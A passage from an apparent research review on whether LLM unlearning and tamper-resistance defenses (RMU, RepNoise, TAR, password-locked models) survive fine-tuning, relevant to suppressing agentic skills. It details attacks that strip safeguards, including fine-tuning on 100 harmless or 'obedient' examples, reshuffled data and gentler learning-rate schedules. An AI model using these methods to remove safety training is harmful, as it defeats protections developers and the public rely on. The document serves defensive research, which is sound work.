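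| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Refusal training, the ordinary safety method, teaches a model to decline dangerous questions, and nobody claims it removes knowledge. Fine-tuning weakened RMU, an unlearning method, more than it weakened refusal training. MMLU scores changed by less than two points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge under every protection.

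Łucki and colleagues also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% without further training. They compared the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, found one direction per layer that accounted for the difference, and removed those directions while the unlearned model was running. A few dozen directions could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

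Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove a whole subject, biology. Their forget set was Wikipedia's biology articles, and their retain set came from history, physics and philosophy. RMU reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%, which is worse than guessing because the model often failed to answer. They then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and accuracy returned to 69.5%. In most of their experiments, 100 steps were enough. Some of those pages must have mentioned biology, but the model could not have learned the subject from them that quickly. They conclude that unlearning methods install a filter that stops the model from answering.

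The choice of fine-tuning text still makes a difference. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to unlearn WMDP material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs based on public articles. They checked that these paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers at 1.27 out of 10 before this fine-tuning and 6.2 after.

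In a simpler experiment, the researchers had Llama 2 7B memorize lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony". They applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the fine-tuned model produced it in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Fine-tuning on other text was much less effective. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%.

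Hu and colleagues attribute this to the form of the forget loss. Gradient ascent and NPO make each word less likely given the words before it, but they don't remove the association between one part of a text and another, so once the model can produce the first part again, it produces the rest too.

They could easily get a model unlearned with RMU to answer multiple-choice questions again, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten content. An attacker who wants written explanations may therefore have regained less than a recovered WMDP score implies.

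Jain and colleagues (2023) offer a common explanation for why so little training is needed. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they argue that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, which remain intact underneath. If unlearning is such a wrapper, the attacker only has to remove it, and almost any training that disturbs it might work. This would also explain the invented birth years. The model had learned them through fine-tuning, so they may have been superficial enough for unlearning to reverse them instead of covering them up.

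### When indirect training falls short

Some newer results are less favorable to the attacker. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of attack data on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about fictional authors and then make it unlearn some of them. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs less of the beginning of a forgotten answer to complete the rest.

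A small Llama model scored 0.035 after unlearning with RMU. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget and retain sets together raised the score to 0.461. One pass over the retain set alone raised it only to 0.039, and fine-tuning on paraphrases of the forgotten examples raised it only to 0.037. Chen and colleagues conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes an attack strong, and that indirect substitutes recover far less. But the forgotten examples alone raised the score only to 0.038. The forget set is small, so one pass over it involves few training steps, and the attacker probably needed both the forgotten examples and enough training.

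No method held out when the training on both sets continued:

| Passes over the data | RMU | NPO | Model that never learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.365 |

Chen and colleagues' own method, which deletes weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material, reached 0.752 after ten passes. The attack data contained the forgotten facts, so any model could learn them from scratch. A model that had never known them scored 0.365 after ten passes (last column). The unlearned models scored at least twice that, which suggests that they had kept much of what they learned before.

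Indirect training was more effective elsewhere in the same paper. For another group of small Llama models unlearned with RMU, training on the retain set alone raised average extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, it raised the score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 27.0% to 42.4%, close to the original 44.6%. The version of Qwen2.5-14B unlearned by gradient difference rose only from 24.5% to 27.5%, although Chen and colleagues class that model as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking. How much indirect data recovers seems to vary with the model, the method and the particular unlearning run, so the ten-example result of Łucki and colleagues is not a general rule.

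Chen and colleagues suggest a reason. A fine-tuning step changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the weight's input, so if ordinary text doesn't activate that input, training on ordinary text won't move the weight. Unlearning that changes only such weights should survive an attack with ordinary text, at least until the attacker finds some of the forgotten examples, which do activate those inputs.

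Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also found that retraining on the forgotten examples restores a model faster than retraining on retained or unrelated text does. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 consecutive removal requests. With mild settings, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining on the forgotten examples brought it back to 80.0%. With aggressive settings, accuracy fell to zero and retraining raised it only to 2.1%, but that model was useless because its accuracy on the retain set was also stuck at 1.8%.

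Xu and colleagues found a partial exception. A version of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, so the model was damaged but still usable. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they had restricted the attacker to retained or unrelated text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

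Xu and colleagues also unlearned mathematical reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B, and report that the internal signs of reversible and irreversible forgetting were consistent across their datasets. Mathematical reasoning is a skill, but it has the ambiguity that led Deeb and Roger to avoid skills.

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning damaged it more generally. After Chen and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B by gradient ascent and retrained it on the retain set, it still scored near 25% on the cybersecurity questions, but its MMLU score was also still near chance. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that methods that appear equally effective at making a model forget can change its internals very differently and can differ in what else they damage. They also distinguish removing the influence of a particular dataset, which is roughly what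 TOFU tests, from removing a concept or behavior, which is closer to what WMDP tests. A safeguard against agentic training would have to do the second, so Chen and colleagues' WMDP results are probably a better guide to it than their TOFU results.

New methods mostly delay the recovery of unlearned abilities. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), an attacker with up to 50 examples needed 820 steps to recover 90% of the original performance after the paper's method was applied, compared with 290 steps for a version of NPO. *BLADE* (2026) acknowledges that both its own method and a recent competitor become less effective after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

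### Skills hidden behind a password

The best evidence on skills comes from research on a different problem, which is that a company testing a model for dangerous abilities may miss one that the model has but doesn't display. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities to test whether fine-tuning would bring them out.

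They trained each model on two kinds of examples:

question → answer from a weak model

password + question + password → answer from a strong model

The resulting model performs well when the prompt contains the password and badly when it doesn't. For coding, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the weak ones from the much smaller Pythia-1B. Because the password brings out the skill, we know the skill is in the weights.

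Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models' ability to solve short programming problems and competition math, explain what is wrong with a piece of code, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the answers for programming and math.

For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. In programming and math, the models came close to what they could do with the password, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full response is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. A worked solution shows the model what a serious attempt looks like, which it can apply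 to other problems, but it could memorize the letters for four multiple-choice questions without changing how it answers a fifth.

The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it separately. The tasks also differed in other ways. For MMLU, for example, they used a different base model and locked it by training directly on the correct answers instead of on a strong model's answers.

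The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Training the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made it perform better than Llama 7B but still much worse than it did with the password, however many answers the researchers used. When the task was explaining code errors, even good demonstrations left the locked model far below its performance with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate them well.

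Unlocking one kind of problem usually unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one area of math, and performance recovered across all areas. When they locked a model on both programming and math, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. This held even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers never locked did little to unlock the rest, whereas ten retain-set examples undid RMU.

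Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for the case where the attacker can recognize a good answer but has none to show the model. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse in math, because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a math problem, so there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed on a model that they had locked into producing random tokens. It often reached good performance in fewer steps when they first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of middling quality.

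These locks may have been easy to break because the researchers added them to finished models, as the wrapper account would predict. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it afterwards. Unlocking them still took only a small number of demonstrations, so installing the lock early helped only a little.

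### What carries over to agentic training

Experiments on unlearning knowledge suggest that if a developer used a standard unlearning method to suppress a model's existing ability to work as an agent, the ability would stay in the weights and return after a little fine-tuning. The same cause of failure should apply because it doesn't depend on the target being a set of facts.

There are several reasons to expect the failure to be worse for agentic skill than for facts. One is that agentic examples are longer. If Greenblatt and colleagues are right that long answers carry more information, a trajectory should be a very efficient demonstration. Trajectories in the LIMI experiment ran to tens of thousands of tokens, while an answer on MMLU is one letter. But trajectories contain a lot of routine tool output, so their information won't grow in proportion to their length.

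Fine-tuning that unlocks abilities in one area may also unlock them in another. An attacker who has trajectories only for software tasks might also recover the model's ability to do research on the web. Unlocking can spread between independent facts only if the same mechanism hides them, but with skills the attacker also benefits from whatever the tasks have in common.

Finally, it would be hard to confine the safeguard to weights that ordinary text doesn't activate. Chen and colleagues' explanation implies that unlearning can survive ordinary fine-tuning if it changes only weights that the retained material doesn't activate. A safeguard against agents would have to leave the model able to plan and code, and those abilities probably use many of the same weights as agentic work. This is another reason fine-tuning a model to write better code might weaken the safeguard by accident.

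All of this is inferred from evidence about facts and short tasks, and the comparison with password locks is the weakest step. Greenblatt and colleagues built the locks to hide a skill, not to resist training. Locking also preserves the skill, because half of the process trains the model to perform well when it sees the password. They acknowledge that this may make the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. An unlearning method gives the model no such practice and might damage the skill as well as hide it. The locked tasks also took a single response each, whereas an agent has to work sensibly over dozens of steps, and one demonstration may not be enough to restore that ability.

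The prediction is less certain if the developer gave the model its agentic skill in a brief fine-tuning run. The results on invented birth years suggest that unlearning can sometimes reverse what fine-tuning added. Reversing the developer's run would leave the planning and coding abilities from pretraining intact, and an attacker could restore the agentic skill by repeating the run. The evidence that unlearning can reverse fine-tuning comes from one dataset of random facts, and RMU mostly failed to remove even those.

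The evidence in this section doesn't apply if the skill is absent from the model. It might be absent if the developer never trained the model as an agent, or perhaps if they distilled the suppressed model into fresh weights. The password experiments began with the skill already in the weights, so they don't measure how much training an attacker would need to teach it.

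## Representation noising and its failure

The unlearning methods described so far mostly blocked access to knowledge that stayed in the weights. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, went further by trying to scramble what a model computes internally when it processes harmful text, so that fine-tuning would have little to recover. Their method, RepNoise, did well in their own tests but badly when other researchers tested it. It is a useful precedent for a safeguard against agentic training because it targeted a behavior, answering harmful questions, rather than a list of facts.

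### Four conditions for a defense

RepNoise aims to satisfy four conditions from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team:

- **Resistance:** the attacker needs as many training steps as possible to push the model's harmfulness past a threshold that the developer has chosen.
- **Stability:** the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
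- **Generalization:** the defense also works against harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build it.
- **Trainability:** users can fine-tune the defended model on harmless data about as quickly and as well as the original.

The earlier paper also defines a strong form of resistance, in which harmfulness stays below the threshold however long the attacker trains. RepNoise only tries to make the attack require more training than the attacker can do. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune at all is still safe from harmful fine-tuning.

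### Three terms and an argument about information

The training data for RepNoise consists of pairs. Each pair has one harmful question, a harmful answer to it, and a safe answer such as a refusal. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 pairs and minimized

loss = L(safe answers) − α × log L(harmful answers) + β × noise loss

The first term is ordinary training on the safe answers, which protects the model's normal behavior. The second is gradient ascent on the harmful answers, with a logarithm to stop it from dominating the sum. The noise loss measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. RepNoise applies the second and third terms at every layer, whereas RMU pushes activations towards one fixed pattern at a chosen layer. (The paper's text and its algorithm swap α and β. The formula here follows the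 algorithm, where α was 1 and β was 0.001.)

The argument for the noise term is that the later layers of a model see the text only through the activations of earlier ones. Let X be the harmful text, Z the activations and Y the model's output. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information. The output can't reveal more about the text than the activations do, so if the activations were the same random cloud for every harmful text, no later layer could tell one text from another. Gradient ascent alone might only teach the last layers to withhold the harmful words, while earlier layers still compute everything needed to produce them.

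This doesn't yet show that the ability would be slow to relearn. To argue that it would be, Rosati and colleagues model the difficulty of fine-tuning as a combination of how far the loss has to fall and how hard the path down is, and argue that removing information increases both. Their proof leaves out the randomness of training and a term describing how gradients spread out or converge along the path. They acknowledge that the gradient term could matter a great deal.

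### The original results

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers from a dataset called BeaverTails. A separate classifier rated the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Both the original and the RepNoise model scored 0.05 before the attack. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, the scores were:

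| Defense | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ascent plus training on safe answers | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The other conditions also seemed to hold. MMLU fell only from 46% to 45%. The defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did, including turning a restaurant description into a structured record. When the researchers left one of five kinds of harm out of the defense and attacked with it, the score never rose above 0.14. Stability suffered somewhat, since the model fully answered 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

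Other results in the paper fit the information argument less well. Without the noise term, the strongest attack raised the score to 0.71, so noise did contribute. But noise without gradient ascent made the model easier to attack than no defense. After the lightest attack, which used 1,000 examples, the model with only noise scored 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

Rosati and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. The probe was significantly less accurate on a version of RepNoise with β = 4 than on the original model. On the version in the table, with β = 0.001, its accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. Yet the β = 4 version, which had lost more information about harmfulness, was less resistant and reached 0.65 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the other. A probe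 tests only whether activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, which is much less information than the content of an answer, but the result still casts some doubt on the claim that RepNoise works by removing information.

### Five shuffles and 100 harmless examples

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the attack on the released RepNoise model with the original code, data and learning rates. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

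An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. If one shuffle in five breaks a defense, ten independent tries would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of breaking it at least once. The larger attack took Rosati and colleagues 26 minutes on four graphics processors, so ten tries would take only about four hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the original training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attack succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became about as harmful as the undefended one. One difference was that the original program trained the model to predict the questions and the blank filler after each answer as well as the answers, so its attack may have been weaker than it appeared.

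They also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. This overlap did not explain the failure. The defended and undefended models still showed no significant difference with 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions that did not overlap with each other or with the defense data.

The most informative attacks used no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model separately on two sets of 100 harmless questions and answers, going through each set 25 times. In one set, the answers came from an assistant that declares itself absolutely obedient. The other set contained ordinary instructions, selected by a method for finding harmless data that weakens safety training. Fine-tuning on either set largely restored the model's harmful answers, and took less than half the computation of fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

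Qi and colleagues conclude that RepNoise may not have removed the information. As with Deeb and Roger's test, this inference is weaker for a skill, since practice on harmless questions could also help with harmful ones. But 100 examples can't teach a model what it needs to know to write coherent answers about many kinds of crime, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

A likely explanation is that RepNoise scrambled activations only when the text looked like the harmful answers in its training data, while the weights kept the same vocabulary, facts and reasoning for use in harmless text. RepNoise would then be another thin wrapper like those Jain and colleagues describe. Qi and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism inside the model, so this is an inference from what the fine-tuning recovered.

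The original paper contained signs of this. Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise defended against fine-tuning on ten examples of an obedient persona, but GPT-4's rating of the defended model's harmfulness still rose from 1.03 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. After fine-tuning on 52,002 ordinary instructions, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one, with a rating of 2.13 compared with 1.68. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own experiments that harmless data can compromise the safety training of other instruction-tuned models too.

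### Stated limits and a later paper

Rosati and colleagues had warned that RepNoise was not a comprehensive defense. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the harmfulness score to 0.74. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, two passes over the data were enough to overcome the defense. RepNoise was also sensitive to how it was trained. Doubling its learning rate or training it for a second pass produced models that the strongest attack in the paper's table could break. Changing the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, from 42 to 7 had the same effect. For a third seed, 17, the paper's text describes strong resistance, but its table gives a harmfulness score of 0.77.

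Qi and colleagues checked their implementation with the RepNoise team, and there seems to have been no direct rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply came two years later in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the RepNoise paper. It shows that even perfect removal of information, as measured by mutual information when the model is released, doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

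Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model predicts a × X. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always predicts zero, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so its gradient at a = 0 is −1, and a single training step of size 1 sets a to 1, making every prediction correct. The input still contained the answer, and one step was enough to make the model use it.

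The paper also shows that two models with identical behavior can differ in how fast they learn. In a language model's attention layers, multiplying one table of weights by a number and dividing another by the same number leaves every output unchanged but changes the effect of each training step. The researchers suppressed a task in a very small language model and needed 280 steps to restore it, but only 25 after rescaling the suppressed model this way. They argue that a guarantee of resistance has to cover the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can easily produce.

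This undermines the original argument's link between removing information and slowing fine-tuning. The original proof is also weak because it counts large gradients as an obstacle to the attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can stay fast when gradients near the released weights are large, and proposes placing the model on a plateau where they are small. Neither paper shows that unlearning is worthless, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say removing information can still slow an attack.

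### What the noise would attach to in an agent

Noising needs text that identifies the unwanted domain. This is fairly easy with harmful questions, because each pair contains the same question, once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. RepNoise masks the words the two texts share and adds noise only to the rest. Without the mask, the defense became erratic, scoring between 0.00 and 0.74 depending on the attack, because the loss pulled the shared words in opposite directions.

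An agent's trajectory is harder to separate from ordinary chats in this way, because both can contain code, error messages and web pages. If the developer adds noise to the error messages, the model will get worse at explaining them. If the developer masks everything that a chat might contain, the remaining differences will mostly be in the format, such as the markers around tool calls and the alternation between the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

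The noise could probably become tied to that format, because the format is consistent and easy to detect, and training tends to use whatever feature most easily separates the two kinds of data. The safeguard might then do very well in the developer's tests, since the model would produce gibberish whenever it started to work as an agent in the expected format. But the model would still be able to plan, code and interpret errors in other formats. An attacker who trained it on trajectories of the same kind of work in a different format might hardly encounter the noise.

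RepNoise's record on unfamiliar data supports this prediction. It withstood fine-tuning on kinds of harm that the developers had withheld from the defense, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails, but it failed against HEX-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions. Fine-tuning on 100 HEX-PHI examples raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. Rosati and colleagues describe the two datasets' questions as similar in nature but different in source, formatting and some categories. The defense may therefore have depended more on the style of the dataset than on the harm in it.

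Extending the defense with 230 other HEX-PHI examples lowered the score after the attack to 0.01. A developer could similarly train the noise on many trajectory formats, but the attacker would choose a format after seeing the finished model.

This prediction is weakest in its reading of the HEX-PHI result. That test changed the source, the format and some of the subject matter together, so it can't show that format alone made the difference. Nobody seems to have applied RepNoise to trajectories, and training it on them might disrupt representations of something deeper than the markers, such as how an agent revises its plan after a failure. That would be a stronger safeguard, but it would also make the model a worse chatbot.

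RepNoise also seems to need a model that already declines the unwanted requests. Rosati and colleagues tried it on the version of Llama 2 7B without safety training. It lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning raised the score to between 0.63 and 0.73, close to the undefended model's. They gave up on testing malicious code because the models they considered didn't refuse to write it. To use RepNoise against agentic training, a developer would probably have to train the model to decline agentic work first, and then pair each trajectory with an example of declining. For a trajectory that repairs a program, that example might be a single reply that explains the repair without running anything.

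A safeguard that fails to prevent harmful short answers could still hinder an agent on long tasks, because the agent has to get many steps right. Suppose an attack removes most of the noise but leaves a 5% chance of error at each step. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, it will finish a 50-step task only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. However, agentic training teaches recovery from errors, and continuing the attack would probably remove more of the noise.

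### When the forbidden training looks like customization

RepNoise passed its trainability test on tasks that have little in common with answering harmful questions. Agentic training is much closer to the fine-tuning that ordinary users want to do. Suppose an insurance company wants a better assistant for its staff, so it fine-tunes a model on records of how they handle claims. A record might show an employee reading an email, looking up the policy, noticing that a document is missing and writing to the customer, which makes it effectively an agentic trajectory.

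A little calculus shows why this is a problem. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the company's data and g_a the gradient of the loss on agentic tasks. After one small step of fine-tuning on the company's data with learning rate η,

change in agentic loss ≈ −η × (g_c · g_a)

where the dot product g_c · g_a is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, the company's training has no immediate effect on agentic ability. If they are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, each customization step lowers the agentic loss by 80% as much as a step of deliberate agentic training would. The real figure is unknown and would change during training. But as long as it is high, a model that the company can customize quickly is also one that an attacker can quickly train as an agent.

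The developer could respond by making both kinds of training difficult, but that would fail the trainability condition. In some of the other models that Rosati and colleagues tested, the attack destroyed the model's fluency. A version of Qwen 4B, asked about stealing corn, began repeating the word "corn". This collapse is acceptable if it affects only models being trained on harmful answers. If the safeguard can't distinguish a claims department's training from an attacker's, the insurance company's model would collapse too.

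*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that its defense resists harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the model's ability to be trained on harmless tasks. This result is encouraging for the trainability condition in general, but the outcome for agents would depend on how much the permitted training overlaps with the forbidden training. The developer could narrow the forbidden target, for instance to tasks that last hundreds of steps, and leave short office procedures trainable. However, a model trained on short procedures might still learn part of what it needs for longer tasks.

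Developers could avoid this conflict by no longer requiring that the model stay trainable. They would release a model that people can run and study but can't adapt, so a hospital could still use it on its own computers but couldn't train it on its discharge letters. Even this would require a much stronger defense than RepNoise, which training on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo.

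## Tamper-resistant training, changed settings and low-rank updates

Unlike RepNoise, TAR, a defense from Tamirisa and colleagues, uses simulated attacks during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In its developers' own tests, TAR beat earlier defenses but failed against LoRA. It also failed when other researchers reshuffled the attack data or raised the learning rate more gradually. Some of these settings are common in ordinary training, so a similar safeguard against agentic training might fail even without a deliberate attacker.

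### How TAR works

The developer first installs a simple safeguard called Random Mapping. The developer assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text line up with those vectors. Ordinary training on the retain set protects the model's other capabilities. Random Mapping resembles RMU, except that RMU pushes every token's activations in the same direction.

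The developer then goes through an outer loop 750 times:

1. Start from the current weights, θ, and simulate an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. At intervals during the attack, test the attacked model on hazardous text that the attack didn't use.
3. Discard the attacked model, return to θ, and change θ slightly so that the attacked model would have done worse and the unattacked model keeps its other abilities.

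In symbols, the outer loop minimizes

total loss = λ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the released model does well on the retain set. λ was 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry. Testing at intervals reduces computation because one 64-step attack also contains many shorter ones.

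To change θ in the right direction, the developer has to know how θ affects the outcome of the attack. Suppose the attack is a single step with learning rate η. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

(I − ηH) × gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the attacker's loss curves. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. There are ways to avoid writing it out, but tracking its effect through 64 steps still takes far too much memory. TAR therefore leaves H out. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to θ as if the attack had only shifted the weights by a fixed amount. This is called the first-order approximation. It makes TAR affordable, but it also means that the outer loop ignores curvature when it updates θ, and curvature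 probably had a lot to do with how TAR failed.

### Maximizing entropy instead of loss

When L_TR is the negative of the attacker's loss, the developer maximizes the loss the attacker is trying to reduce. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this raised the loss only at the first step of the simulated attack, so the attacker started from a worse position but could recover quickly.

Maximizing entropy worked better. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

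entropy = −sum of p × log p over all tokens

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.8. With this objective, entropy eventually approached the maximum at every step of the simulated attack, and the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau.

One plausible reason for the difference is that loss has no upper limit, so an enormous loss at the first step can make the average over all steps look excellent even if later steps go badly for the defender. Entropy can't exceed 11.8 at any step, so the outer loop can only keep improving by raising entropy at later steps too.

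The plateau also lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one test, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biology for 1,000 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 1,100. An older unlearning method, LLMU, failed in under 20 steps. Among simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer attacks produced longer plateaus.

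### The claimed robustness

The paper's claims differ between versions. The original, from August 2024, reported tests against 28 attacks, which it called adversaries, and resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A later revision reports 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with each attack run three times, for 500 steps by default.

In the revised version, the average WMDP biology score after an attack was 35.2% for TAR, 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for Llama 3 8B without a defense. TAR averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity, both close to guessing. Some attacks succeeded despite these low averages, and TAR also damaged the model's other abilities.

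The team also tested each part of TAR separately on biology:

| Version | Before attack | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Outer loop only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random Mapping makes the released model score badly, and the outer loop provides almost all the resistance to fine-tuning. With the outer loop alone, the model scored near 47% on biology before the attack, and fine-tuning on biology lowered that score on average. The attack must therefore have done some damage as well as failing to teach the model.

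TAR was much less effective at protecting a behavior. Tamirisa and colleagues also used it to make a model keep refusing harmful requests. During training, simulated attackers trained the model on harmful answers, and an outer loop favored weights from which the model would still prefer to refuse after such an attack. They then fine-tuned the model on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. After this attack, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its normal safety training. Before the attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the other. This version of TAR used only 100 rounds of the outer loop, so more training might have helped. Tang and Khanna's adaptation of TAR to deception did better, but they tested it against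 only ten steps of fine-tuning.

### New shuffles, a gentler schedule, the retain set and LoRA

Qi and colleagues, who also retested RepNoise, repeated three of the TAR paper's biology attacks on the released model with the original code. Each attack trained all the weights on the forget set for 1,000 steps. According to the TAR paper, two had failed completely and the third had raised WMDP biology accuracy only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published numbers fell within the range of their results, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's.

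The TAR team later found a bug that helps explain this. The data-shuffling software had ignored their choice of seed, so their test attacks presented the examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. After fixing the bug, they also saw results vary at 1,000 steps, though they report that TAR held consistently for 500. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's-level study at MIT, likewise found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some initializations and fail from others.

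Qi and colleagues no longer needed repeated tries after they changed the learning-rate schedule. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate from near zero to its full value over the first 30 steps (warmup), then kept it constant. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. With this schedule, every run recovered most of the lost accuracy.

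They then used the same schedule to fine-tune the model on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the hazardous questions again largely returned. The retain set was related to the forgotten subject. It seems to be what remained of a collection of biology-related text after a language model separated out the cellular biology for the forget set. But it excluded the material TAR was supposed to remove, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, as with RMU and RepNoise.

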